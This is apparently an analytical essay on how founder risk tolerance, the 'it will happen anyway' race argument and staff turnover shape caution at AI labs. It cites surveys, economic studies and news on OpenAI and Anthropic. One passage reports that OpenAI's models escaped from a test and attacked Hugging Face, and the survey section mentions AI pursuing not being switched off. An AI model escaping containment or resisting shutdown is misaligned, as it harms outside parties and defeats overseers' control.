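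Clearview AI, the start-up that broke through, copied billions of photos from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites without asking anyone. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets links to other pictures of that person. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it by January 2020, according to Hill's first *Times* report, excerpted in Hot Air's *The secretive company that might end privacy as we know it* (2020). Much of the software was openly available by then. Hill told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one".

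The Clearview case resembles the unilateralist's curse in that several companies were able to act and one was willing, but Clearview doesn't seem to have made an honest mistake about the common good. Its founders "worried about the reaction to their product" (Hill, 2021, *Your Face Is Not Your Own*), and they kept it quiet. They also had less to lose than the largest companies. Facebook has paid $5 billion to settle one privacy case and $2 billion to settle others over face data, according to *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a *Times* report reprinted by the Oman Observer. A start-up with no reputation and little money can accept a legal risk that would alarm a large company's lawyers, so the companies differed more in how much risk they would tolerate than in how much they perceived.

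It's also hard to say whether the true value was negative. On Fresh Air, Hill said a federal officer used Clearview to find a child abuser who appeared in the background of someone else's Instagram photo. She also described Randall Reed, who spent a week in jail in Atlanta after Clearview matched him to a thief in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited.

The companies whose photos Clearview had taken sent letters telling it to stop, but as of Hill's 2023 interview none had sued. A legal settlement in 2022 with the American Civil Liberties Union did more, closing the database to businesses and private individuals, Marketplace (2023) reports, though police still use it. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview is also fighting a British fine and says an order to delete data could end its business. Meanwhile, its database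 grew from 3 billion faces in January 2020 to 30 billion, Hill told the EFF. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that would start from a face and research the person's background and associates.

Once one company has acted, the others have less reason to hold back. Facebook's parent company, Meta, considered face recognition for its smart glasses in 2021 but dropped it over technical and ethical problems. When the *Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning it again, the company said in a statement that "some products already exist in the market". Those products probably weren't the main reason for Meta's return to the idea. *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade* (Huang and Perloff) points to less aggressive regulators, and Meta, in an internal document, welcomed the fact that its critics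 would be busy with other things. In June, Meta removed face-recognition code from its app a day after the magazine *WIRED* found it, but denied that the timing was related, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

### "It will happen anyway, so better us"

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value no matter who takes it. Many people who build advanced AI reject that assumption. They agree that the technology is dangerous, but say somebody will build it regardless and the world is safer if the builder is careful.

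Elon Musk gave half of this argument in June 2025, after years of warning about AI. He had concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. He didn't say in those remarks that his taking part would make AI safer. Without that claim, the argument explains why taking part might do no harm, but not why it would do good.

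The full argument depends on three numbers. Suppose a lab thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it builds the system and 20% if a rival does, and that a rival is 90% likely to build it if the lab holds back. The lab then estimates an 18% risk from holding back (90% of 20%) and a 10% risk from building, so it builds.

Suppose five such labs are equally careful, and each would really run a 20% risk. Each believes it is twice as safe as the others, so all five go ahead. The real risk is then 20%, but it would have been zero if they had all stayed out. Each lab was right that the others would build, but the others built because they had reasoned the same way. If each had thought the chance of a rival going ahead was below 50%, they would all have stayed out, even though they thought AI was just as dangerous.

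At least four of the five must be wrong in thinking they are the safest. They can make this mistake without being vain. If labs are equally safe and make unbiased errors when comparing themselves with others, about half will conclude that they are safer than average, and the argument will persuade those labs. It therefore selects for self-confidence, which people can have while greatly fearing the technology. This helps explain how people who give alarming estimates of the risk can end up running AI companies. Sam Altman, for example, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI.

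Even a lab that really is safer than its rivals can raise the overall risk by joining the race, because it may not win. Suppose the lab with a 10% risk has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, and its entry makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk from 20% to 25%. The overall risk is then 22%, compared with 20% if the lab had stayed out. The lab would need more than a one-in-three chance of winning for its entry to lower the risk.

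The physicist Joseph Rotblat got two of these judgements wrong, by his own later account. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on one. His disclosure set off the British bomb project, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

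The argument is sound when rivals would go ahead whatever the lab did, the lab is safer in ways that outsiders can check, and its entry displaces more dangerous work instead of speeding it up. Entering must also be the best option available. *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies this last condition to researchers who say that China will build advanced AI if they don't. Someone who sincerely thought it would be terrible for either side to build it would at least bring up an international treaty. The supplement suggests that the China argument is mostly an excuse, partly because OpenAI's founders didn't use it at the start. The argument could still be true today, but a lab that relies on it should be trying hard to change that.

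In 2011 Google could have made the same argument about face recognition. Schmidt expected another company to cross the line, and he was right. But Clearview didn't launch its app until 2017, so the world got about six more years without it. Clearview was also a small company, which a lawsuit could shut out of most of the private market. Armstrong thinks large companies have more reason to worry about the curse than small ones, because they can release a product to so many people at once that governments may struggle to withdraw it. Google might have built a gentler version, perhaps one that only recognised people who had agreed to it, but it would also have made searching for strangers by face normal much sooner.

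## What kinds of founders start companies and get funded

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began as small independent organisations, so how cautious they are today may depend partly on who starts companies and which founders investors back. Founders might tolerate more risk than other people, or they might misjudge the odds. Economists have found some evidence for both, but nearly all of it comes from ordinary businesses.

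### Founders who can live with the risk

The economist Frank Knight suggested in 1921 that people who mind risk less are more likely to start firms and do worse at running them. *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship* (Hvide and Panos, 2013) tested this in Norway, where residents report their assets to the tax authorities every year. The study followed 397,019 men who had jobs and were aged 25 to 50 in 1993. It treated owning shares at some point between 1995 and 1999 as a sign of risk tolerance. Between 2000 and 2007, 6,307 of the men started a company.

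About 2.9% of the share owners founded a company, compared with 1.3% of the others, partly because share owners were richer and better educated. After controlling for income, wealth, education and work history, share owners were still about 50% more likely to found a company and about 70% more likely to found a high-tech one. Men with large debts relative to their income also founded companies more often, as did men whose cars had powerful engines for the car's size.

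Hvide and Panos measured risk tolerance before the companies existed, so running a company can't have caused the difference, but money might have. NBER's *Stock Market Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, which also uses Norwegian records, reports that households were more likely to start a business after very large gains on their shares, especially if they had little wealth beforehand. But when Hvide and Panos left out everyone whose shares had done better than government bonds, the link between owning shares and founding a company became stronger.

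The share owners' companies did worse, with about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets. Hvide and Panos's explanation is that bolder people will quit a job for a weaker idea. A cautious person earning $100,000 a year might leave only for a business that should bring in $150,000 on average, while a bold person with the same salary would leave for $110,000. Bold founders would then include many people with mediocre ideas that a cautious person would have dropped.

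In Norway, competition later did little to remove these founders. Share owners made up 17% of the men but about 31% of the founders. Their companies were slightly less likely to last four years, which would reduce them only to about 30% of the founders whose companies survived.

The Norwegian data give less support to the idea, from March's model, that bold competitors come first because their results vary more. The share owners' profits were only about 5% more variable than other founders' profits. Their risk tolerance seems to have lowered their companies' performance more than it increased the variation in it. But most of these companies were small, and few can have been competing for a prize that only one competitor could win.

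The evidence from personality tests is less clear. In 2001, Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth combined 12 studies and concluded that entrepreneurs are more inclined to take risks than managers, particularly entrepreneurs who want their companies to grow. Miner and Raju (2004) disagreed in *Risk propensity differences between managers and entrepreneurs*, citing 14 studies that Stewart and Roth had not included. The two groups of studies mostly used different tests, so some of the disagreement is probably about what the tests measure.

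*Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, Kerr and Dalton, 2019) used a prize lottery to compare how founders, hired chief executives, inventors and other employees handled risk at four sites of a shared workspace for innovative firms. According to William Kerr's summary, the founders tolerated the most risk, even in small gambles, and the hired leaders' personalities typically fell between those of founders and employees. This comparison is closer to the technology industry than the Norwegian one, but the founders were tested after they had started their companies, and a few years of running a start-up might have made them more tolerant of risk.

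Successful founders may be more careful than founders in general. When researchers asked a group of highly successful entrepreneurs to choose between ventures, 83% picked one of the two with the lowest chance of a loss.

### Founders who misjudge the odds

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) describes a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, they put their chances of success at 8.1 in 10, and a third put them at 10 in 10. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

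The owners were much less optimistic about similar businesses, giving "any business like yours" an average of 5.9 chances in 10 of success. Of the owners, 68% rated their own chances higher than those of similar businesses, and 5% rated them lower. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as those with a lot.

That pattern matters for AI because the argument "it will happen anyway, so better us" persuades a lab only if the lab thinks it is safer than its rivals. Most founders of AI labs will think so if they judge their own safety the way these owners judged their own prospects, but that is a guess, since nobody asked the owners about safety. The typical owner had also been in business for a year and was working 60 hours a week when surveyed, and people tend to overstate the merits of a choice they have already made. Some of the optimism may be a result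 of founding a company, in which case it would be weak evidence about who decides to found one.

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) avoids the timing problem by using an experiment. Participants decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so if there were five more entrants than winners, the entrants as a group earned nothing. Chance determined the entrants' ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill determined it in others. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill.

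The overcrowding was worst among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would pay. They considered their own skill but seem to have forgotten that the other participants had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect". AI founders may make a similar mistake, since they have usually been the cleverest person in most groups and now compete with others who have been too.

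There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. People may enjoy betting on their own skill even when they judge it correctly. Also, building advanced AI is hard, and in other entry games too few people entered contests with hard tasks, while too many entered contests with easy ones, because people tend to assume they are worse than others at hard things.

Confidence that a company will succeed is also different from confidence that its product is safe. The distinction matters much more for AI than for most businesses, because greater confidence in success can mean less confidence in safety. A founder who is sure of building a system smarter than any human has more reason to fear it than one who expects to build a decent chatbot.

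Hvide and Panos studied risk tolerance and overconfidence together in Norway. They took frequent share trading as a sign of overconfidence, because it usually hurts returns. Frequent traders were more likely to found companies, but controlling for trading barely changed the effect of risk tolerance. So ordinary founders seem to be both more tolerant of risk and more overconfident than other people, with the two traits operating more or less separately.

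A person could also take a long shot without being overconfident or liking risk in general. Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018), in *Career Lotto*, tracked 13,447 tennis players from the age of 13 and estimated what each could expect to earn as a professional. Teenagers were more likely to quit when their likely earnings were more variable, as ordinary dislike of risk would predict, but more likely to continue when they had a small chance of enormous winnings. Without that chance, boys would have been 23% less likely to continue and girls 5% less likely. Trying to be first to build advanced AI offers a small chance of an unusually large reward, so it may attract people who avoid other risks.

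### Founders who broke rules when they were young

Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, used a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were aged 15 to 22. In 1980 the participants answered 20 questions about things like shoplifting, fighting, drug dealing and trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein compared those who later ran incorporated businesses with those who worked for a salary. (They treated other self-employed people, many of them carpenters or truck drivers, as a separate group.)

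The future founders had broken more rules, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This difference is small overall, but they were twice as likely as employees to say that they had taken something by force. They had also scored higher on a test of learning aptitude, and having both traits had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. For someone at the 75th percentile on the test and a quarter of a standard deviation above average in rule-breaking, this additional effect raised the odds of running an incorporated business by 6.6%.

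In Norway, the trait that led men to start companies was also associated with worse results, but in this study a combination of ability and rule-breaking predicted both starting a company and earning more from it. Competition between companies would strengthen a selection effect like this one.

Levine and Rubinstein warn against treating their index of teenage rule-breaking as another measure of risk tolerance. The index was only weakly related to how the same people valued a gamble in 2006, and it may capture aggression or indifference to rules more than a taste for risk.

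Taking something by force is more relevant to AI than buying shares, because most of the worry about AI labs concerns harm to other people, and buying shares puts the buyer's own savings at risk. Still, the participants were teenagers describing their own behaviour, and the median incorporated business in the survey had two employees, so the results are weak evidence about the heads of frontier labs.

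### Why an investor may want the riskier company

An investor in a start-up can lose only the money they put in, but their possible gain has no upper limit. This can make a risky company attractive to the investor even when it would leave everyone else worse off.

Suppose an investor can put $10 million into one of two companies. The steady company has a 50% chance of paying back $40 million. The bold company has a 10% chance of paying back $400 million and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $500 million. In all other cases the company fails, and the investor gets nothing back from a failure or an accident.

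| Average result | Steady company | Bold company |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's profit | $10 million | $30 million |
| Harm to other people | $0 | $50 million |
| Profit minus harm | $10 million | −$20 million |

The bold company is worth $20 million more to the investor than the steady one, but the steady one is worth $30 million more to society. If the investor had to pay for the accident, the bold company would lose $20 million on average, and the investor would prefer the steady one too.

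Most investors also own shares in many companies at once, so they can tolerate a 90% chance of failure in a company like the bold one. With 20 such companies, all independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one pays off and the same chance that at least one has an accident.

Unlike an investor, a founder has only one company and can't spread the risk. Someone who runs the bold company will end up with nothing nine times out of ten, and a sensible person with a good job might decline. Those who accept are likely to tolerate risk, overrate their chances or hope for a huge payoff. An investor who wants bold companies will therefore end up with such founders without looking for them. Some of the founders' boldness comes from pressure rather than temperament, however, because a founder who would rather build the steady company may have to promise the bold one to get any money.

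The example assumes that the company with the larger possible gain is also the more dangerous one, which may not be true. Investors who care about variance also want a chance of enormous success, and Hvide and Panos' results suggest that risk tolerance alone won't provide that chance. The largest AI companies now need so much money that backing one is a major commitment even for a very rich investor. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have all invested in AI labs, have other large businesses that a scandal could damage. Carlsmith similarly argues that responsible developers may find it easier to raise money.

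### The founders who were worried about AI

The AI labs don't fit this pattern well, because several of their founders were initially more worried about AI than almost anyone else. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and in 2011 Legg said that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements over issues including how seriously to take safety.

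Some of their investors were worried too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on threats to human survival, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. But worried investors aren't necessarily cautious. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. In an interview that year with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he would take, with some caveats, a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it.

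In 2019 OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The cap would have made no difference in the example above, where the bold company's best result is 40 times the stake.

These cases count against the idea that funding selects people who can't see the danger, but they don't rule out selection for risk tolerance. Thousands of people were worried about AI in the 2010s, and most of them wrote papers, gave money or did nothing. The few who responded by building AI were plausibly among the boldest of this group, even if they were more careful than the typical technology founder. Or they may have differed mainly in what they believed, for instance that someone else was bound to build it. Nobody seems to have measured the risk tolerance of AI founders, so it's hard to say which explanation is right.

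The research on ordinary founders can't settle the question either, because it mostly concerns risks to people's own savings and careers. The successful entrepreneurs who avoided losses chose differently with their own money than with an investor's, so their choices may not show how they would handle risks to strangers. Many AI developers also aren't start-ups. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Alibaba and Meta are large corporations that build their own models. Hired managers make many of the decisions at companies like these, but Meta's founder controls the company, so a large corporation can still reflect one founder's appetite for risk.

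People who work on AI safety have argued on an online forum about whether their field needs bolder founders. One side says that people who worry about catastrophe are sceptical, theoretical and averse to risk, and rarely charm investors or launch products. They conclude that the field should deliberately recruit people who do, or that talent will go elsewhere. The other side replies that investors can back risk-seeking founders only because the investors' losses are limited. They say a safety organisation that goes wrong could do unlimited harm, so its founder should be cautious, especially given the unilateralist's curse.

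Defenders of bold founders answer that a small safety start-up can hardly make things much worse when the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. This seems right for a company that sells testing tools, for example, but even the person who made the argument counted starting a new frontier AI company among the exceptions.

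## Who joins AI labs, who leaves and who is dismissed

A frontier AI lab's caution depends partly on who works there, not only on its founder, because hundreds of researchers and engineers decide what to test, how long to look for faults and when to raise an alarm. If cautious people are less likely to join, or quicker to leave, the lab's staff will end up less cautious than the field it recruits from.

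### How leaving and hiring add up

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, half of whom are cautious. Each year 20% of the cautious staff leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab hires nobody. After three years, about 26 of the cautious staff remain (50 × 0.8³) and about 36 of the others (50 × 0.9³). The cautious share has fallen from 50% to 41%.

If the lab replaces everyone who leaves, and half of the new hires are cautious, the share of cautious staff is 44% after three years. It keeps falling until it settles at a third, because the new cautious staff also leave at 20% a year. To stay at 50%, the lab would need two-thirds of its new hires to be cautious.

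However, AI labs have mostly been growing, which makes departures matter less. In a lab that doubles in size every year, more than half of the staff at the end of each year are new, so the staff as a whole soon resemble the new hires. The table shows the share of staff who are cautious after three years in a lab where that share started at 50%.

| Cautious share of new hires | Lab stays the same size | Lab doubles every year |
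|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 67% | 50% | 64% |

In the lab that doubles in size, the share of cautious staff barely changes if half of the hires are cautious, even though cautious staff leave twice as fast as the others. If only 30% of hires are cautious, the share drops to 30%, and it would drop almost as far if nobody ever left. For a company growing this fast, who applies and who gets hired matter more than who resigns.

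The example gives all staff equal weight, but losing one person with the authority to delay a release could matter more than losing fifty engineers.

### Who takes the job

Whether people join an AI lab depends on their beliefs about AI as well as their attitudes to risk. Suppose a frontier lab offers jobs to four researchers. Ana thinks advanced AI is many decades away, so she sees almost no danger in it and no reason to leave her university. Ben, Carla and David all expect it soon and put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Ben thinks the benefits are worth that risk and accepts, while Carla disagrees and declines. David agrees with Carla that the benefits aren't worth the risk, but he accepts because he believes somebody will build the system anyway and that he can make it slightly safer.

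The two people in the lab now put the risk at 15%, while the two outside put it at about half that on average. The people in the lab look more worried than the rest of the field, even though Carla, who refused to help build the system because of the danger, isn't one of them.

If real labs recruit this way, we would expect researchers who take advanced AI seriously to fear it more than their colleagues do, and some of them to be more eager to build it as well. We would also expect lab staff to give higher estimates of the risk than researchers elsewhere.

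### What AI researchers in general believe

The first prediction fits a large survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and it analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the people contacted. (The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey.) About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, was inevitable.

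Of these believers, 5% gave existential risk or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) as their main worry, compared with 1% of the disbelievers. The believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey doesn't show whether the same individuals held both views, but a company that recruits believers in AGI will tend to get more people who hold each of them.

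Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. The question asked for a single worry, so the other 97% may include people who also see a danger of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, and 4% of respondents gave those.

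The survey's comparison of universities with industry mildly supports the idea that company researchers are less worried. Industry researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also slightly more worried about jobs (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%), and about as likely as academics to think that most people don't understand AI's potential risks. "Industry" is also a broad category that includes, for example, researchers who build fraud detectors for banks.

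Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts about their knowledge of safety research. It went to 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as not being switched off. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

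Respondents also rated how much they agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among safety researchers. But people in industry agreed less than academics that safety work is a waste of time (1.86 against 2.29). At most 18 respondents worked in industry, so either difference between industry and academia could be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

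Field found a correlation of only 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement about overstated risks. Reading more about safety might make AI researchers worry more, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers to estimate the probability of outcomes such as extinction. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the latest survey, from 2024, sums up respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey is more useful for comparing companies with universities. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. The median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both industry and academia, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*,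 and 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts criticizes the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its far lower response rate and for leaving out a fifth of its completed surveys. The London team objects that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts seems to have the better sample, since it paid people to respond and didn't mention risk in the invitation. But neither survey found the large gap between industry and academia that would suggest companies attract people who can't see the danger.

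Beliefs about risk are also different from views about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that holds for researchers generally, the frontier companies are moving faster than most of their field would like.

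### What people at the frontier believe

Surveys rarely reach enough staff at frontier AI companies to support any conclusions about that group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts, nine of whom said they worked for such a company.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of frontier staff. It reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, which for this study included Meta and xAI, and four had done so in the past. The interviews were mostly about AI that can do AI research and so help build its own successors, which 20 of the 25 counted among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

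The frontier researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All seven frontier researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed the possibility and that these conversations were encouraged. One was impressed by how openly the company's leaders talked about the dangers. A doctoral student, by contrast, said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

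Some interviewees at labs attributed the difference partly to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies. That is how Ben and David end up in the lab while Ana stays at her university. A former frontier researcher's explanation was that people inside the labs had watched one argument for slow progress after another turn out to be wrong. If so, some of them became believers after they joined. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that the labs depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Interviews with seven volunteers can't show which explanation matters most, though all three could be partly true.

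Individual estimates from the frontier are easier to find. Dario Amodei's 25% and Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% are not unusual there. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, whose models trail the frontier.

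All of these figures except LeCun's are at least twice the 5% that the median researcher gave in 2023, though the questions were different. Axios also notes that people inside a lab may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain about a technology without precedent.

People who publish such numbers may also have reasons to overstate or understate them. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. But in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express more fear in private.

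Public positions can also change. In 2023 Sam Altman signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, and urged senators to require licences and outside audits. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). He may have become less worried about AI, or more worried about regulation or losing to competitors.

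Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This is one insider's impression, but it counts somewhat against the idea that worried people gradually leave. An obvious explanation at Anthropic is that its most senior people include founders who left OpenAI partly over safety, while a company that grows quickly may fill its other posts with people who are less concerned. In that case, average caution would fall as the company grew, as it does in the table when only 30% of hires are cautious.

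Like the founders' early warnings, these estimates suggest tolerance of risk more than ignorance of it. But a high estimate alone can't show whether the person who gave it accepts the risk, as Ben does, or thinks that staying out wouldn't help, as David does.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 OpenAI lost a large part of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated and described them as people "individually giving up". OpenAI replied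 that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

If Kokotajlo's count is right, 47% of the group left in about eight months. In the lab from the first example, losing 47% of the cautious staff and 10% of the others would cut the cautious share from 50% to 37% in a year, a bigger drop than three years at the original rates would cause. But Kokotajlo didn't give a departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, which the comparison needs. He is also a critic of the company, and he said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

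The thirty people who left were a small part of OpenAI's staff, so their departure can't have changed the company's average level of caution much. But it could have changed what the others thought normal. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. If he is right, each departure leaves the remaining worried employees a little more isolated, and some of them will change their minds instead of leaving.

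Several well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and LeCun, think the AI safety community exaggerates the threat to humanity. If they are right, OpenAI may have lost little of value, but a company can become less cautious even if its caution was unnecessary.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, is a more ambiguous case. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Only weeks before the reported disbanding, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI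 self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. The newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so this isn't selection, although a reorganisation can make a company more or less cautious without changing who works there. Constantin's original objection was that no single team now has a full overview. But specialists who work closer to the people building the models might catch some problems sooner.

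Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, had worked on pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought neither was acting responsibly, though for different reasons. His complaint about OpenAI was about risk perception. He wrote that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His complaint about Anthropic was about competitive pressure, combined with the belief that advanced AI will be built anyway, so it is better that they build it. He thought its staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

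Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment. The AP noted in its report, which Fortune carried, that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said, and they kept their jobs at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. All three thought the technology could kill everyone but made different choices, so the size of the danger alone probably didn't decide who left. Coxon may have been less willing than the other two to take part in a gamble, or less hopeful about what he could achieve from inside the company.

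Many departures have nothing to do with caution about AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that many employees left xAI in February 2026 and that some people elsewhere quit in protest that month. One Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry.

### Three dismissals

Companies can also select their staff by dismissing people. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the complaint was about how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals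 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced a rule that most employers have, and the three happened to work on safety. If the researchers are right, it removed people for being cautious. That would select against caution more directly than resignations do, because the company chooses who leaves. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between these accounts.

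Most of OpenAI's other employees probably don't know why three of their colleagues were dismissed, and this uncertainty matters more than the loss of three jobs. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Someone who isn't sure why a colleague was fired may keep quiet to be safe, and a cautious applicant may look elsewhere. These effects could occur even if the dismissals were justified, though legal protection for whistleblowers could weaken them.

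### Those who moved, stayed or came back

People who leave one frontier lab often join another. Leike now works at Anthropic. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024, is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both.

Moves like these change how much labs differ in caution more than they change the caution of the frontier as a whole. Suppose two labs have 100 staff each, half of them cautious, and ten cautious people move from one to the other. The first lab is now 44% cautious and the second 55%, but the two together are still at 50%. If the second lab then pulls ahead, the leader is more cautious than before. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic, which had the top-ranked model in November 2026. But Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI a strong new competitor, so their departure may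 have sped up the whole race.

Many people who worry about AI also stay at the labs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

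The statement shows that concern is common at these companies, but not how much anyone would give up because of it. It includes no request for any company to slow down now, and signing it alongside one's own chief executive doesn't take much courage. Several signatories said they were under pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

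Some people who leave return in another role. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, after warning that humanity would probably lose control of superintelligence without better alignment. As a director, he could influence the company's caution more than several researchers do, if the other directors listen to him.

The net effect is hard to judge from the news. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but people who consider resigning and decide to stay get little attention. Carla, who turned the job down, doesn't appear in any count. No lab publishes how often its more worried employees leave compared with the rest.

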